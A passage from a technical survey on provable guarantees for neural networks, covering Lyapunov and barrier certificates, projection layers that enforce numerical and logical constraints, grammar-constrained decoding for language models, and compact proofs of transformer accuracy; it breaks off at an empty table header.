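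- For a cart balancing a pole (four variables), they proved convergence to a small set around the goal, in 21 hours. The proven region is over 330 times larger than the best earlier one, or about four times larger in each direction.
- For a drone moving in a vertical plane (six variables), they proved in 58 hours only that it never leaves a certain set. They tested convergence with attacks, which found no counterexample.
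- For a drone moving in three dimensions (twelve variables), attacks still found states at which V did not decrease. All of more than a million simulated flights nevertheless converged.

The twelve-variable controller therefore has no proof of stability, though it may still be stable, since a controller can be stable even if the V trained with it is wrong. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap for a ten-variable system. The Lyapunov function could be learned, but such functions remain difficult to verify with either dReal or α,β-CROWN.

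Published proofs have also contained mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier verification of an aircraft with six state variables had skipped parts of the box, and training failed once they fixed this. Li and colleagues report that two earlier methods did not ensure the controller holds the machine still at the goal, which makes their convergence claims unsound.

### Systems with thousands of variables

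Proofs for much larger systems rely on special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. In these systems, a higher state now never leads to a lower state later, and any state above an unsafe one is also unsafe. If the barrier function is monotone too, the highest corner of a box gives the worst case for the whole box. A finite number of checks near the boundary of the safe region can then replace a search through its interior, and a simulator can run these checks. A pendulum lacks this structure, because a higher angle now can mean a lower angle half a swing later.

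Another approach divides a system into weakly connected parts. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) finds a controller and a Lyapunov function for each part from one recorded trajectory, then combines them into a proof that the whole network is stable. This works if disturbances fade as they pass between the parts. For example, if two parts each pass on half of the error they receive, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.25 after one round trip. The method handles up to 2,000 state variables, but only if the system's equations are polynomials.

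Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation needed to find barrier functions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the training loss from bounds on whole sets of states, so a loss of zero is a proof and no separate verification is needed. The computation its operations require grows polynomially, but training may not reach zero loss. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, train a language model to propose barrier functions. Searching for a barrier function and its proof together is a hard optimisation problem, but checking a proposal is a convex one, which solvers handle efficiently. They report a speedup of several orders of magnitude over traditional numerical methods. The language model does not have to be reliable, because the check rejects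 any proposal it cannot prove.

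## Numerical limits on outputs: layers that project onto the allowed set

A constraint layer moves a network's raw output into the allowed set, so that each answer obeys limits such as those a barrier function sets on a controller's action. Clipping is enough for one output with fixed limits, but limits that involve several outputs at once are harder to enforce.

### One linear limit

Suppose the output is a vector y and the rule is aᵀy ≤ b, where aᵀy is the sum of the outputs weighted by the entries of a. Both a and b may depend on the input x. If the raw output breaks the rule, the nearest allowed point lies on the boundary, where aᵀy = b, and the shortest way there runs at a right angle to the boundary, along a. Moving from y to y − ta lowers the weighted sum by t‖a‖², where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. The step that just reaches the boundary is therefore t = (aᵀy − b)/‖a‖².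 If the raw output already obeys the rule, it should stay where it is, and a ReLU covers both cases:

P(y) = y − a × ReLU(aᵀy − b)/‖a‖².

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example in which the first output must be at least x times the second, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. At x = 1, the raw output [3, 5] breaks the rule. Since aᵀy = −3 + 5 = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, the layer subtracts a once and returns [3, 5] − [−1, 1] = [4, 4]. At x = 0.5, the first output only has to be at least 2.5, so the layer leaves [3, 5] unchanged.

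*Stable and Interpretable Multi-Mode Rheological Universal Differential Equations* (2026) uses this formula to keep a learned model of how materials flow consistent with thermodynamics.

### Several limits at once

When there are several limits, adjusting the output to meet one can break another. Suppose two generators must together produce exactly 10 units of power, and the first can produce at most 6. The network outputs (8, 3). Lowering the first generator to 6 gives (6, 3), which is one unit short. Sharing the missing unit equally gives (6.5, 3.5), which exceeds the first generator's limit again. In general, no formula gives the nearest allowed point, so a layer would have to solve an optimisation problem for every input.

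HardNet gives up the nearest point and keeps a formula. The rules take the form bˡ ≤ Ay ≤ bᵘ, where each row of the matrix A defines a weighted sum with a lower and an upper limit. An equality has two equal limits. The layer computes

P(y) = y + A⁺[ReLU(bˡ − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − bᵘ)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by A shows that the layer clips each weighted sum to its own range. For the generators, the two sums are the first generator's output and the total. The proposal (8, 3) has sums of 8 and 11, which the layer clips to 6 and 10, giving (6, 4). For the proposal (5, 3), the layer keeps the first generator at 5 and returns (5, 5), although (6, 4) is also allowed and is closer to the proposal.

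The formula requires that, for every input, at least one output satisfies all the rules. It also requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so there can't be more rows than outputs. A maximum for the second generator would add a third row for only two outputs, and the formula would no longer apply.

### Why the layer loses no approximation power

Min and Azizan prove that if a family of networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, the same networks with the layer can still do so for every function in that class that obeys the rules. They assume that the inputs come from a closed, bounded set and that A varies continuously with the input.

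The proof compares the error before and after the layer. The target function obeys every limit, so the network can exceed a limit by no more than the difference between its weighted sum and the target's. The correction is therefore at most a constant times the network's error, and the error after the layer is at most

K = 1 + 2‖A‖‖A⁺‖

times the error before it, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. If K varies with the input, the proof uses its upper bound. To get within δ of the target, one can take a plain network that is within δ/K and add the layer.

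For the generators, K is about 6.2. If the right answer is (5, 5) and the network proposes (6, 5), the error is 1. The layer returns (6, 4), which raises the error to 1.41. Moving to the nearest allowed point would give (5.5, 4.5) and an error of 0.71. This nearest-point projection never increases the Euclidean error when the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

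The theorem shows that a good network exists, but training might not find it. At (8, 3) the layer clips both sums, so a small change in the proposal still gives (6, 4) and the gradient is zero. Min and Azizan consider this rare in practice because other examples in the same batch usually still provide a gradient. They also suggest training without the layer for the first few epochs. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a layer that maps each proposal to a different point in the interior of a convex set.

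### HardNet's three experiments

Min and Azizan compared HardNet with plain networks and with DC3, a method Donti, Rolnick and Kolter introduced in 2021. As *Only Project Once* (2026) describes it, a DC3 network predicts some of the outputs, computes the rest from the equalities, and then reduces violations of the inequalities by gradient descent. In the generator example, it would predict 8 for the first generator and compute 2 for the second. If each gradient step removed a fifth of the excess over 6, the first generator would still be at 6.21 after ten steps. Training through many such steps also takes a lot of memory.

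The first task was to learn a function on [−2, 2] from 50 examples between −1.2 and 1.2, with a known limit at every input. The second was to minimise a function of 100 variables under 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, the most constraints HardNet allows. In the third, a simulated wheeled robot had to avoid two obstacles, and barrier functions set the limits on its accelerations. The usual alternatives to HardNet are the optimisation solver IPOPT for the second task and CBF-QP, which solves a small optimisation problem at every state, for the third.

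The result column gives the error for the first task and the quantity to minimise for the other two, so lower is better for all three tasks. The robot's violations accumulate along its path.

| Task | Method | Result | Largest violation | Training time | Running time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Plain | 1.85 | 3.16 | 2.24 s | 0.14 ms |
| Function | DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 15.67 s | 6.02 ms |
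| Function | HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 5.62 s | 0.88 ms |
| Optimisation | Plain | −27.43 | 15.1 | 78 s | 0.32 ms |
| Optimisation | DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 3,607 s | 9.61 ms |
| Optimisation | HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 1,344 s | 6.69 ms |
| Optimisation | IPOPT | −14.28 | 0 | none | 1,182 ms |
| Robot | Plain | 422 | 158 | 256 min | 0.23 ms |
| Robot | DC3 | 480 | 6.86 | 638 min | 15.71 ms |
| Robot | HardNet | 519 | 0 | 370 min | 2.71 ms |
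| Robot | CBF-QP | 948 | 0 | none | 579 ms |

HardNet multiplied training time by 2.5, 17 and 1.4, and running time by 6, 21 and 12. It still ran 177 times faster than IPOPT, whose solutions were about 1% better, and 214 times faster than CBF-QP. The robot controlled by HardNet achieved a much lower objective value than the one controlled by CBF-QP, because CBF-QP only stays close to a controller designed without accounting for the obstacles, while the network learns to lower the objective over the whole path.

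The plain networks' scores are misleadingly good because their outputs violate the constraints. In the optimisation task, the plain network reached −27.43 by violating all 50 equalities and 12 of the inequalities. Adding a penalty for violations brought the result to −13.13, but the network still violated every equality, by up to 0.4. The plain network's cost of 422 in the robot task likewise includes paths that violate the safety limits.

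HardNet's low error in the first task depends on how close the limits are to the right answers. At x = −2, far from any training example, the lower limit and the right answer are both 5. At x = 2, the upper limit is −1.5 and the right answer is −2. When the training examples covered the whole range, HardNet's error was 0.06 and the plain network's was 0.04.

The projection layer can take up most of the running time. *DAE-HardNet* (2025), which extends the idea to differential equations, found that projection was the slowest part of the system and that its running time was roughly proportional to the size of the problem. It suggests removing the layer after training if the corrections have become tiny. The network would then run at normal speed but lose its guarantee.

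### Convex sets and guarantees in the limit

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses the nearest-point projection and extends it to general convex sets. It represents the allowed set as the overlap of two simpler sets, adding auxiliary variables if necessary. One contains the points that satisfy the equalities, and the other is often a box. A formula gives the nearest point in each set, and the Douglas–Rachford algorithm combines the two projections iteratively until both give the same point.

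The generators show how this works. Starting from (8, 3), the algorithm first moves to the nearest point with a total of 10, which is (7.5, 2.5). It then clips the first generator to 6 and carries the correction into the next step. With one natural choice of settings, the first generator's output after successive steps is

7.5, 6.75, 6.375, 6.1875, …

Each step halves the excess over 6, and the second generator always supplies the rest of the total of 10. So whenever the algorithm stops, the equality holds exactly (apart from rounding), but the inequality is still violated. After 12 steps the excess is below 0.001, the tolerance that Grontas and colleagues use. More steps make it as small as desired, unless the allowed set is too thin for the algorithm to converge.

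Training can compute the gradient without storing all these steps. At the limit, one more step would change nothing, and this condition gives a system of linear equations for the gradient, which Πnet solves approximately.

Training Πnet for 25 epochs on a 100-variable optimisation problem like HardNet's took 4 seconds on a graphics processor. The same training took about 10 minutes with cvxpylayers, a general-purpose solver layer that runs only on ordinary processors. On an ordinary processor, Πnet took 28 seconds, so its specialised algorithm accounts for a speedup of about 21 times and the hardware for a further 7 times.

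Πnet's speed advantage depends on which solver it is compared with and how many problems are solved together. For a similar problem with 1,000 variables, Πnet took 6.3 milliseconds and IPOPT took about 10 seconds. For a small convex problem, Πnet took 5.5 milliseconds, while OSQP, a conventional solver, took 0.6 when it could reuse work from earlier problems. When 1,024 of these small problems were solved together, Πnet took 13 milliseconds in total and OSQP took 619.

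Adding the layer only after training, to save training time, can give worse solutions. Suppose the rule is y ≤ x, and the best output without the rule is x + 2. Projection gives x, although the objective may be lowest at x − 2 among the allowed outputs. Grontas and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 100-variable problem, with about 8 seconds of training for each. Solutions were 0.2% worse than the solver's when the layer was present during training and 2.2% worse when it was added later.

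Zhu, Zhang and Hou (2026) report less favourable results for Πnet in *Convex-SKM-Net*, which tests it against their own layer. On a drone control task, Πnet needed 400 steps before every test output was within 0.001 of the limits. With that many steps, it took 76 to 304 milliseconds, while MOSEK, a conventional solver, took 5 to 20. On one problem for a 300-node power grid, Πnet took 20.9 seconds, compared with 0.41 for MOSEK, and still missed the tolerance on 0.8% of the tests.

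Their layer replaces each curved limit with a straight one, computed from the rule's value and slope at the current point. For convex rules, the straight limit never excludes an allowed point, but it may still admit points that break the rule. The layer corrects the output for the most violated limits together, then repeats from the new point. For the rule y² ≤ 1 and a raw output of 2, the first two corrections give 1.25 and 1.025. The layer met the tolerance on every test, taking 0.9 to 3.1 milliseconds for the drone and 23 to 42 milliseconds for the grid problem. Like Πnet, it generally needs infinitely many corrections to reach the allowed set exactly.

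### More rules than outputs

In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) remove HardNet's limit on the number of linear rules and its requirement that the rules be independent. Their layer tries different subsets of the rules, treats each rule in a subset as an equality, and keeps the resulting points that satisfy all the rules. It then returns whichever of these points is closest to the raw output. They also prove that the layer preserves approximation power.

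Suppose the second generator can produce at most 5. For the proposal (8, 3), the subsets give these candidates:

| Rules treated as equalities | Candidate | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| First generator = 6 | (6, 3) | No, total 9 |
| Second generator = 5 | (8, 5) | No, total 13 |
| Total = 10 | (7.5, 2.5) | No, first too high |
| First = 6, second = 5 | (6, 5) | No, total 11 |
| First = 6, total = 10 | (6, 4) | Yes |
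| Second = 5, total = 10 | (5, 5) | Yes |

CAffNet returns (6, 4), the closer of the two allowed points. It can also learn to shift a candidate along a boundary if that improves the objective. The output may jump when two candidates are equally close.

With m rules, there can be up to 2^m − 1 subsets. Zhao and colleagues tested a problem with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. Counting each equality as two inequalities gives 11 rules and 1,023 subsets of up to five rules. Training took 1,334 milliseconds per epoch, compared with 11.5 milliseconds for a network with soft constraints. Running the 1,000 test inputs took 1,298 milliseconds, about 1,100 times as long as the soft-constraint network's 1.17 milliseconds. IPOPT took 25.7 seconds. A version that tries fewer subsets reduced both training and test times by about 45% with the same results. HardNet, used outside its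 conditions, violated almost every equality, by up to 0.014 on average.

### Curved rules

An obstacle makes the allowed set non-convex, since the midpoint between a position on its left and one on its right may lie inside the obstacle. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that rules be linear or convex. Its layer approximates every rule by a linear one at the current point, takes a shortened HardNet step, and repeats. Shortening the step keeps the point closer to where the approximation is accurate. It also lets the point move towards the boundary of a rule it already satisfies, which is sometimes the only way into the allowed set.

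The violation provably shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but only under assumptions that fail for some starting points. For example, a robot that must stay outside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin has to satisfy y₁² + y₂² ≥ 1. At the centre, the slopes of y₁² + y₂² in both directions are zero, so the step is zero and an output that starts there never leaves the obstacle.

In a test with 50 variables and 80 constraints, the layer took 500 steps for each input. On average, its solutions were 1.4% worse than IPOPT's, while DC3's were 13.6% worse. The layer's largest remaining violation was 0.058, in the equations for the robot's motion. DC3 satisfied those equations exactly but violated the obstacle rule by up to 0.066. Goertzen and colleagues don't report running times.

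### Where the allowed set comes from

All these layers require someone to specify which outputs are allowed for each input. Sometimes a known law determines the allowed outputs. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026), which builds on HardNet, gives the example of flow conservation at each node of a transport network.

The allowed set is often harder to derive. For the wheeled robot, Min and Azizan had to combine the distance to an obstacle with the rate at which that distance changes to get a barrier function that limits the accelerations the network chooses. Distance alone would not work, because its rate of change depends on the robot's speed but not on those accelerations.

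The allowed set can also be empty. In the example from the section on stable controllers, the next state is 1.5x + u, and the machine must keep |x| ≤ 1.8 with a push u between −1 and 1. At x = 1.8, pushes between −1 and −0.9 satisfy both limits. If a gust moves the machine to 1.9, the push must be −1.05 or lower, which the motor can't deliver, so no layer can find an allowed output.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee covers only the specified rules, which may omit a hazard or rest on an inaccurate model of the system. A layer that handles one input at a time can't enforce a property that compares outputs for two inputs unless someone first turns it into limits for each input. For example, the layer can keep every credit score between 0 and 1, but a higher income could still lower the score.

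## Logical rules and grammars on outputs

A network that labels photographs can break a logical rule, for example by reporting a cat but no animal. Layers that enforce numerical limits move an output a short distance to an allowed point, but a label is either present or absent, so a layer that enforces a logical rule has to select a whole combination of labels that obeys it. The number of such combinations can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

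Suppose the labels are cat, dog and animal, and the rule is that every cat and every dog is an animal. The rule allows five of the 2³ = 8 combinations, which are the four that include "animal" and the one with no labels. With 100 kinds of animal instead of two, it allows 2^100 + 1 combinations, too many to list.

For some rules, even one solution is hard to find. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Sudoku, where checking a completed board is quick but every known method for solving large boards takes exponential time in the worst case. Networks that learn the rules from examples are unreliable. SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits but only 3.2% of those with 17 to 34, although the rules were the same. If an efficient layer could always find a solution for every rule of this kind, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Practical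 layers therefore depend on rules whose structure makes solutions easier to find.

### Compiling a rule into a circuit

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace a classifier's last layer with one that gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero. If q(y | x) is the probability of combination y for input x, and c(x, y) is 1 if the rule allows y and 0 otherwise, the layer computes

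p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the total probability of all the allowed combinations.

Suppose the network gives cat a probability of 0.6, dog 0.2 and animal 0.45, and treats the labels as independent. Accepting every label above 0.5 would give a cat that is not an animal. The layer instead spreads the probability over the five allowed combinations:

| Combination | Before | After |
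|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.216 | 0.345 |
| No labels | 0.176 | 0.281 |
| Animal only | 0.144 | 0.230 |
| Cat, dog and animal | 0.054 | 0.086 |
| Dog and animal | 0.036 | 0.058 |

The "before" column adds up to Z = 0.626, but the layer can compute this number without the list. If "animal" is present, each of the other labels can be present or absent, and if "animal" is absent, they must all be absent. So Z = 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.626, and each further kind of animal adds only one multiplication. A circuit is a graph of such sums and products. Existing tools compile a logical formula into a circuit once, before training, and the time to compute Z then grows with the size of the circuit.

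Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on shortest paths in a 4 × 4 grid. A plain network predicted a valid path in 7.0% of cases, networks trained with soft logical penalties in 75.2% to 91.6%, and the network with the layer in 100%. The predicted path was exactly correct in 5.6% of cases for the plain network, at most 30.1% with penalties, and 37.6% with the layer. On 12 × 12 terrain maps from the game Warcraft II, the layer raised the share of valid paths from 56.9% to 100% and of exactly correct paths from 55.0% to 78.2%.

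This method is limited because some rules have no small circuit. CCN+, which Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) describe in *CASPER*, avoids circuits by moving each label's score into an interval that the rules permit. In the example, the score for "animal" must be at least as high as those for "cat" and "dog", so it rises from 0.45 to 0.6. But CCN+ works only with yes-or-no labels, so a variable with 900 possible values, such as a position on a 30 × 30 grid, becomes 900 separate labels.

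### Correcting one variable at a time

CASPER, the layer that Konathala and colleagues propose, handles variables with many values directly. In their simplest example, a network classifies the colour of a shape, and the rule is that the shape is always yellow. The network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. CASPER makes yellow the most likely colour by averaging it with the colour that beats it, leaving a small gap, here 0.01:

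- yellow: (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405
- the previous favourite: 0.405 − 0.01 = 0.395
- the third colour: still 0.2

If the rule permits several values, CASPER raises the probability of the most likely one. The formula sometimes changes more probabilities than an exact projection would, but Konathala and colleagues prove that it always selects the same value as the projection.

With several variables, an early choice can leave a later variable with no permitted value. Suppose that big shapes are always circles and red shapes are always squares. A layer that picks "red" and then "big" has no shape left to choose. CASPER prevents this by compiling the rules in advance. It goes through the variables from last to first and looks for rules that could leave a variable without any value. In this example, it adds a rule that no shape can be both big and red. Once CASPER has picked "red", it must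 pick "small" and then "square".

The order of the variables can change CASPER's answer. In the animal example, the order cat, dog, animal gives "cat" and "animal". If "animal" comes first, CASPER rejects it because its probability is below 0.5, and then has to reject "cat" too. Both answers obey the rule, but a semantic probabilistic layer would compare whole combinations and choose "cat" and "animal".

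Compilation takes time proportional to at most

(r + n) × k^(w + 1),

where r is the number of rules, n the number of variables and k the largest number of values a variable can take. The conflict width w measures how strongly the rules connect the variables. For each variable, one counts the earlier variables that share a rule with it, including rules that compilation may add, and w is the highest count.

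In Sudoku, every cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so w is at least 20. With nine digits (k = 9), k^(w + 1) exceeds 10^20. Konathala and colleagues therefore enforce the rule separately on each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Correcting a column can break a row, so this does not guarantee a valid board. In their tests, 66.0% of the boards were completely correct, compared with 25.2% for the best alternative.

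In path-finding, rules about which neighbouring cells belong to a path have a conflict width that grows with the grid. To reduce the width, they use one variable for the position at each step, and require each position to be next to the previous one and the walk to reach the goal in time. Each step then depends only on the one before it, so the width w is 1 for any grid. A walk can visit a cell twice, so a program removes any loops afterwards.

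### Valid paths and consistent sums

The table shows results on Warcraft maps. A path is optimal if no other path costs less. Konathala and colleagues stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example.

| Method | Valid, 12 × 12 | Optimal, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Optimal, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CTSketch, an approximate method | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
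| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER, added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER, removed after training | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |

On the large grid, CASPER makes every path valid, but only 40.5% of the paths cost at most 10% more than the best path. Adding the layer after training gives nearly the full benefit, so developers can use it on an existing network without retraining. A network trained with the layer loses almost all the benefit when the layer is removed, so it did not learn the rule during training.

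Semantic probabilistic layers timed out on both grids in this comparison, although Ahmed and colleagues had reported 78.2% exactly correct paths on the smaller one, more than CASPER's 73.9%. The timeouts may have occurred because Konathala and colleagues compiled the step-by-step version of the problem for these layers, which has 143 moves on the 12 × 12 grid. They also left out methods that predict the cost of each tile and then run a shortest-path algorithm, which always returns a valid path. They call these methods a strong alternative but consider the task different, because the algorithm rather than the network chooses the route.

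In a second test, a network reads a set of handwritten digits and predicts their total, which must equal the sum of the predicted digits. With 16 digits, a plain network met this rule in 4.3% of cases and also got 4.3% of the totals right. With CASPER, the network met the rule in 100% of cases and got about 85% of the totals right. Both networks read about 99% of the digits correctly, and 0.99^16 is about 0.85, so CASPER's totals are about as accurate as adding up the predicted digits would be.

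With 1,024 digits, a training epoch took 240.3 seconds with CASPER and 239.2 with CTSketch, the fastest method that Konathala and colleagues class as having no guarantee. The guarantee therefore added almost no time, but this is a weak comparison because CTSketch computes its totals by adding up its own digits, so it also satisfies this rule. On the 30 × 30 maps, where CTSketch breaks the rule, CASPER took 80.8 seconds per epoch and CTSketch took 18.0.

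Only 2.4% of CASPER's totals for 1,024 digits were correct. A single misread digit usually makes the total wrong, and the rule cannot detect the error because the total still matches the digits as they were read.

### Masking tokens with a grammar

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the model can choose by using a grammar, a formal description of the permitted texts. A parser follows the text written so far and determines which tokens could still lead to a permitted text. A mask then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For example, if a data format requires a price to be a number, the mask gives a quotation mark zero probability at the start of the price.

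If the mask is exact, every completed output obeys the grammar, whatever the model's weights are. Not every tool is exact. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that SynCode's approximation lets some invalid tokens through, and that another tool, Formatron, rejected about a third of the valid database queries tested.

Masking also distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose a form accepts only a whole number or the word "unknown", but the model puts most of its probability on 12.5. It starts with "12" with probability 0.9 and with "unknown" with probability 0.1. After "12", it continues with ".5" with probability 0.99 and stops with probability 0.01. Without a mask, the model would write "12" alone with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so "unknown" would be about 11 times as likely. The mask permits both first tokens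 but forbids ".5" after "12", so the masked model answers "12" 90% of the time.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that keeping the correct proportions would require weighting each token by the probability that the model will go on to complete a valid text. A semantic probabilistic layer does the equivalent when it divides by Z, the total over all complete outputs. A language model generally has too many possible continuations to sum, so a mask rescales the token probabilities at each step instead.

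### Time per token

The simplest way to compute a mask is to test every token with the parser at every step, but with current vocabularies that takes 128,000 to 262,000 tests per step. Li and colleagues do most of this work in advance. A parser keeps a stack of unfinished constructs, such as open brackets, and their method works out which stacks permit each token. It merges the results into a finite-state machine that reads the stack once and looks up the finished mask. The table gives their times for the Llama 3 vocabulary. A JSON schema specifies the fields and types that an output in JSON, a common data format, must have.

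| Grammar | Li's method, per token | LLGuidance, per token | XGrammar, per token | Preparation for Li's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON schemas | 2.3 µs | 73 µs | 26 ms | 28 seconds |
| Java | 2.4 µs | 1.4 ms | 310 ms | 8 minutes |
| SQL | 2.6 µs | 0.8 ms | 325 ms | 78 minutes |

With this method, the models ran almost as fast as without a grammar. Preparing the SQL grammar took 255 GiB of memory, but developers need to do this only once for each grammar and vocabulary. After 20 to 40 seconds of use with a new JSON schema on the smallest models, the method has saved as much time over LLGuidance as the preparation took.

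Li and colleagues' figures for XGrammar are much worse than those in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026). Chavan found that XGrammar slowed most models by only 1.6% to 3.7%, and Outlines, another tool, by 9% to 13%. An extra 26 milliseconds per token would be a 3.7% slowdown only if the model took 0.7 seconds per token, which is far slower than models of this size run. Li and colleagues used a single processor thread and converted the schemas into general grammars, which may explain some of the difference.

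Masks also work for diffusion language models, which do not have to generate text from left to right. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) reports that enforcing a grammar increased the average time for a JSON task from 9.71 to 9.91 seconds.

### Whether masking makes answers worse

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided that the grammar permits it and that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. If Y is a permitted answer and Z₁, Z₂, … are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step of writing it, masking changes its probability from P(Y) to

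P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …).

Each Z is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall. In the example, "12" rises from 0.009 to 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, and "unknown" stays at 0.1. The theorem does not help in this case because the grammar excludes the correct answer, 12.5.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. With the same prompt and reasoning, masking the final answer raised the accuracy of six models by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. The mask also required exactly four letters, so some of the gain came from that extra information. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the losses in earlier studies mainly to differences in the prompts, because a model that must reason inside a JSON field receives different instructions from one that reasons freely.

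Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, concludes the opposite, blaming the decoder rather than the request for a format. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), JSON constraints raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut that of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. The mask may not be the only cause of that drop. In one of the four tasks, the constrained runs used about half as many tokens in total as the plain ones, so the prompts or the number of attempts probably differed too.

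The theorem does not settle the dispute, because it assumes fixed reasoning, and a mask applied from the first token can change how the model reasons. Nguyen and colleagues tested only simple formats. A sensible precaution is to let the model reason freely and mask only the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens in their experiments.

Masks often help small models, because small models make more formatting errors than large ones. When Li and colleagues enforced JSON schemas, the share of correct answers rose from 28.3% to 56.6% for Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, and from 55.6% to 68.7% for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion.

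### Types in generated code

The same kind of mask helped little with Go programs. The share of tasks the models solved at the first attempt rose by at most 0.3 percentage points, so few failures were due to syntax alone.

A program can be grammatical and still fail to compile. The grammars in these tools can require matching brackets, but they can't check that a program declares each variable before using it or never passes text to a function that takes a number. Type-constrained generation adds these checks to the mask. The decoder records the type of every variable and permits a token only if the program can still be completed without a type error.

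This is harder than checking the types in a finished program. Suppose a function must return a number, and the only variable available is `name`, which holds text. The mask can't forbid `return name`, because the model may extend it to `return name.length`, which returns a number. It has to search for a sequence of operations that turns text into a number. If it finds one, it permits a full stop after `name` but not a semicolon, which would end the statement too early. If the search has a depth limit, the mask may forbid some valid programs.

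The finished function has the right type but may still be wrong. For example, a function meant to return a person's age could return `name.length`, which compiles but gives the number of letters in the name.

### Valid form and wrong content

A mask guarantees only the form of completed outputs. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that a mask does not guarantee that the model will finish. Most systems limit answer length, and a JSON object cut off halfway is invalid. When Verma limited answers on a school mathematics test to 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B reached the limit on 59.2% of the questions.

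Chavan measured form and content separately for five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Without a mask, 78.6% to 100% of the outputs matched the required schema, depending on the model, and with a mask all of them did. The mask also corrected some content. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "4.98" instead of 4.98, and the mask forced them to write numbers, which were correct.

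The mask did not help when a model got the task wrong. One prompt called for a web search and an email, but the schema required only one action. Qwen3-0.6B requested the search and left out the email, with or without the mask. Llama 3.2 1B requested both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter schema could have required both actions, but it could not have ensured that the email made sense.

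## Proofs and bounds on average accuracy

A grammar mask guarantees the form of every answer but not how many answers are right. To address that, one can prove a statement about the average, such as

the probability that f(x) is the right answer, for a random input x, is at least b.

A single wrong answer doesn't refute a bound on average accuracy. The ACAS Xu bounds on the unsafe share of a region have the same form, with a safety rule in place of the right answer. A bound is vacuous if it would hold for any network, as a bound of at least 0% accuracy would.

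### Picking the largest of K numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks differ only in their random seed. Each has one attention layer, which sets how much weight each number gets, and no ReLU layers. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

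The brute-force proof runs a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47, or 140 trillion, arithmetic operations. Each number added to the list multiplies the count of possible lists by 64.

Shorter proofs use an explanation of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, and then copy each number in proportion to the attention it receives. For the list 10, 12, 11, 3, the number 12 gets about 73% of the attention, 11 gets 21% and 10 gets 6%, so 12 receives the highest score.

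Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of wrong numbers can be no worse than the worst of them alone. To cover the list above, the proof only has to check lists made up of 12, the final 3, and copies of either 10 or 11. The final number needs separate treatment because the network computes its answer at that position. The proof therefore checks only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. Its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 here), so Gross and colleagues call it cubic.

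Subcubic proofs don't check all these combinations. They group the numbers that are well below the largest, assume the worst case within the group, and bound some parts of the network separately. With these shortcuts, a proof can count a list as wrong even though the network gets it right.

Gross and colleagues also tested 604 networks on longer lists or a larger vocabulary. The table covers the networks with a vocabulary of 64. For lists of more than four numbers, they estimated the true accuracy from samples.

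| Numbers in the list | True accuracy | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic | Proven, cubic | Operations, subcubic | Proven, subcubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
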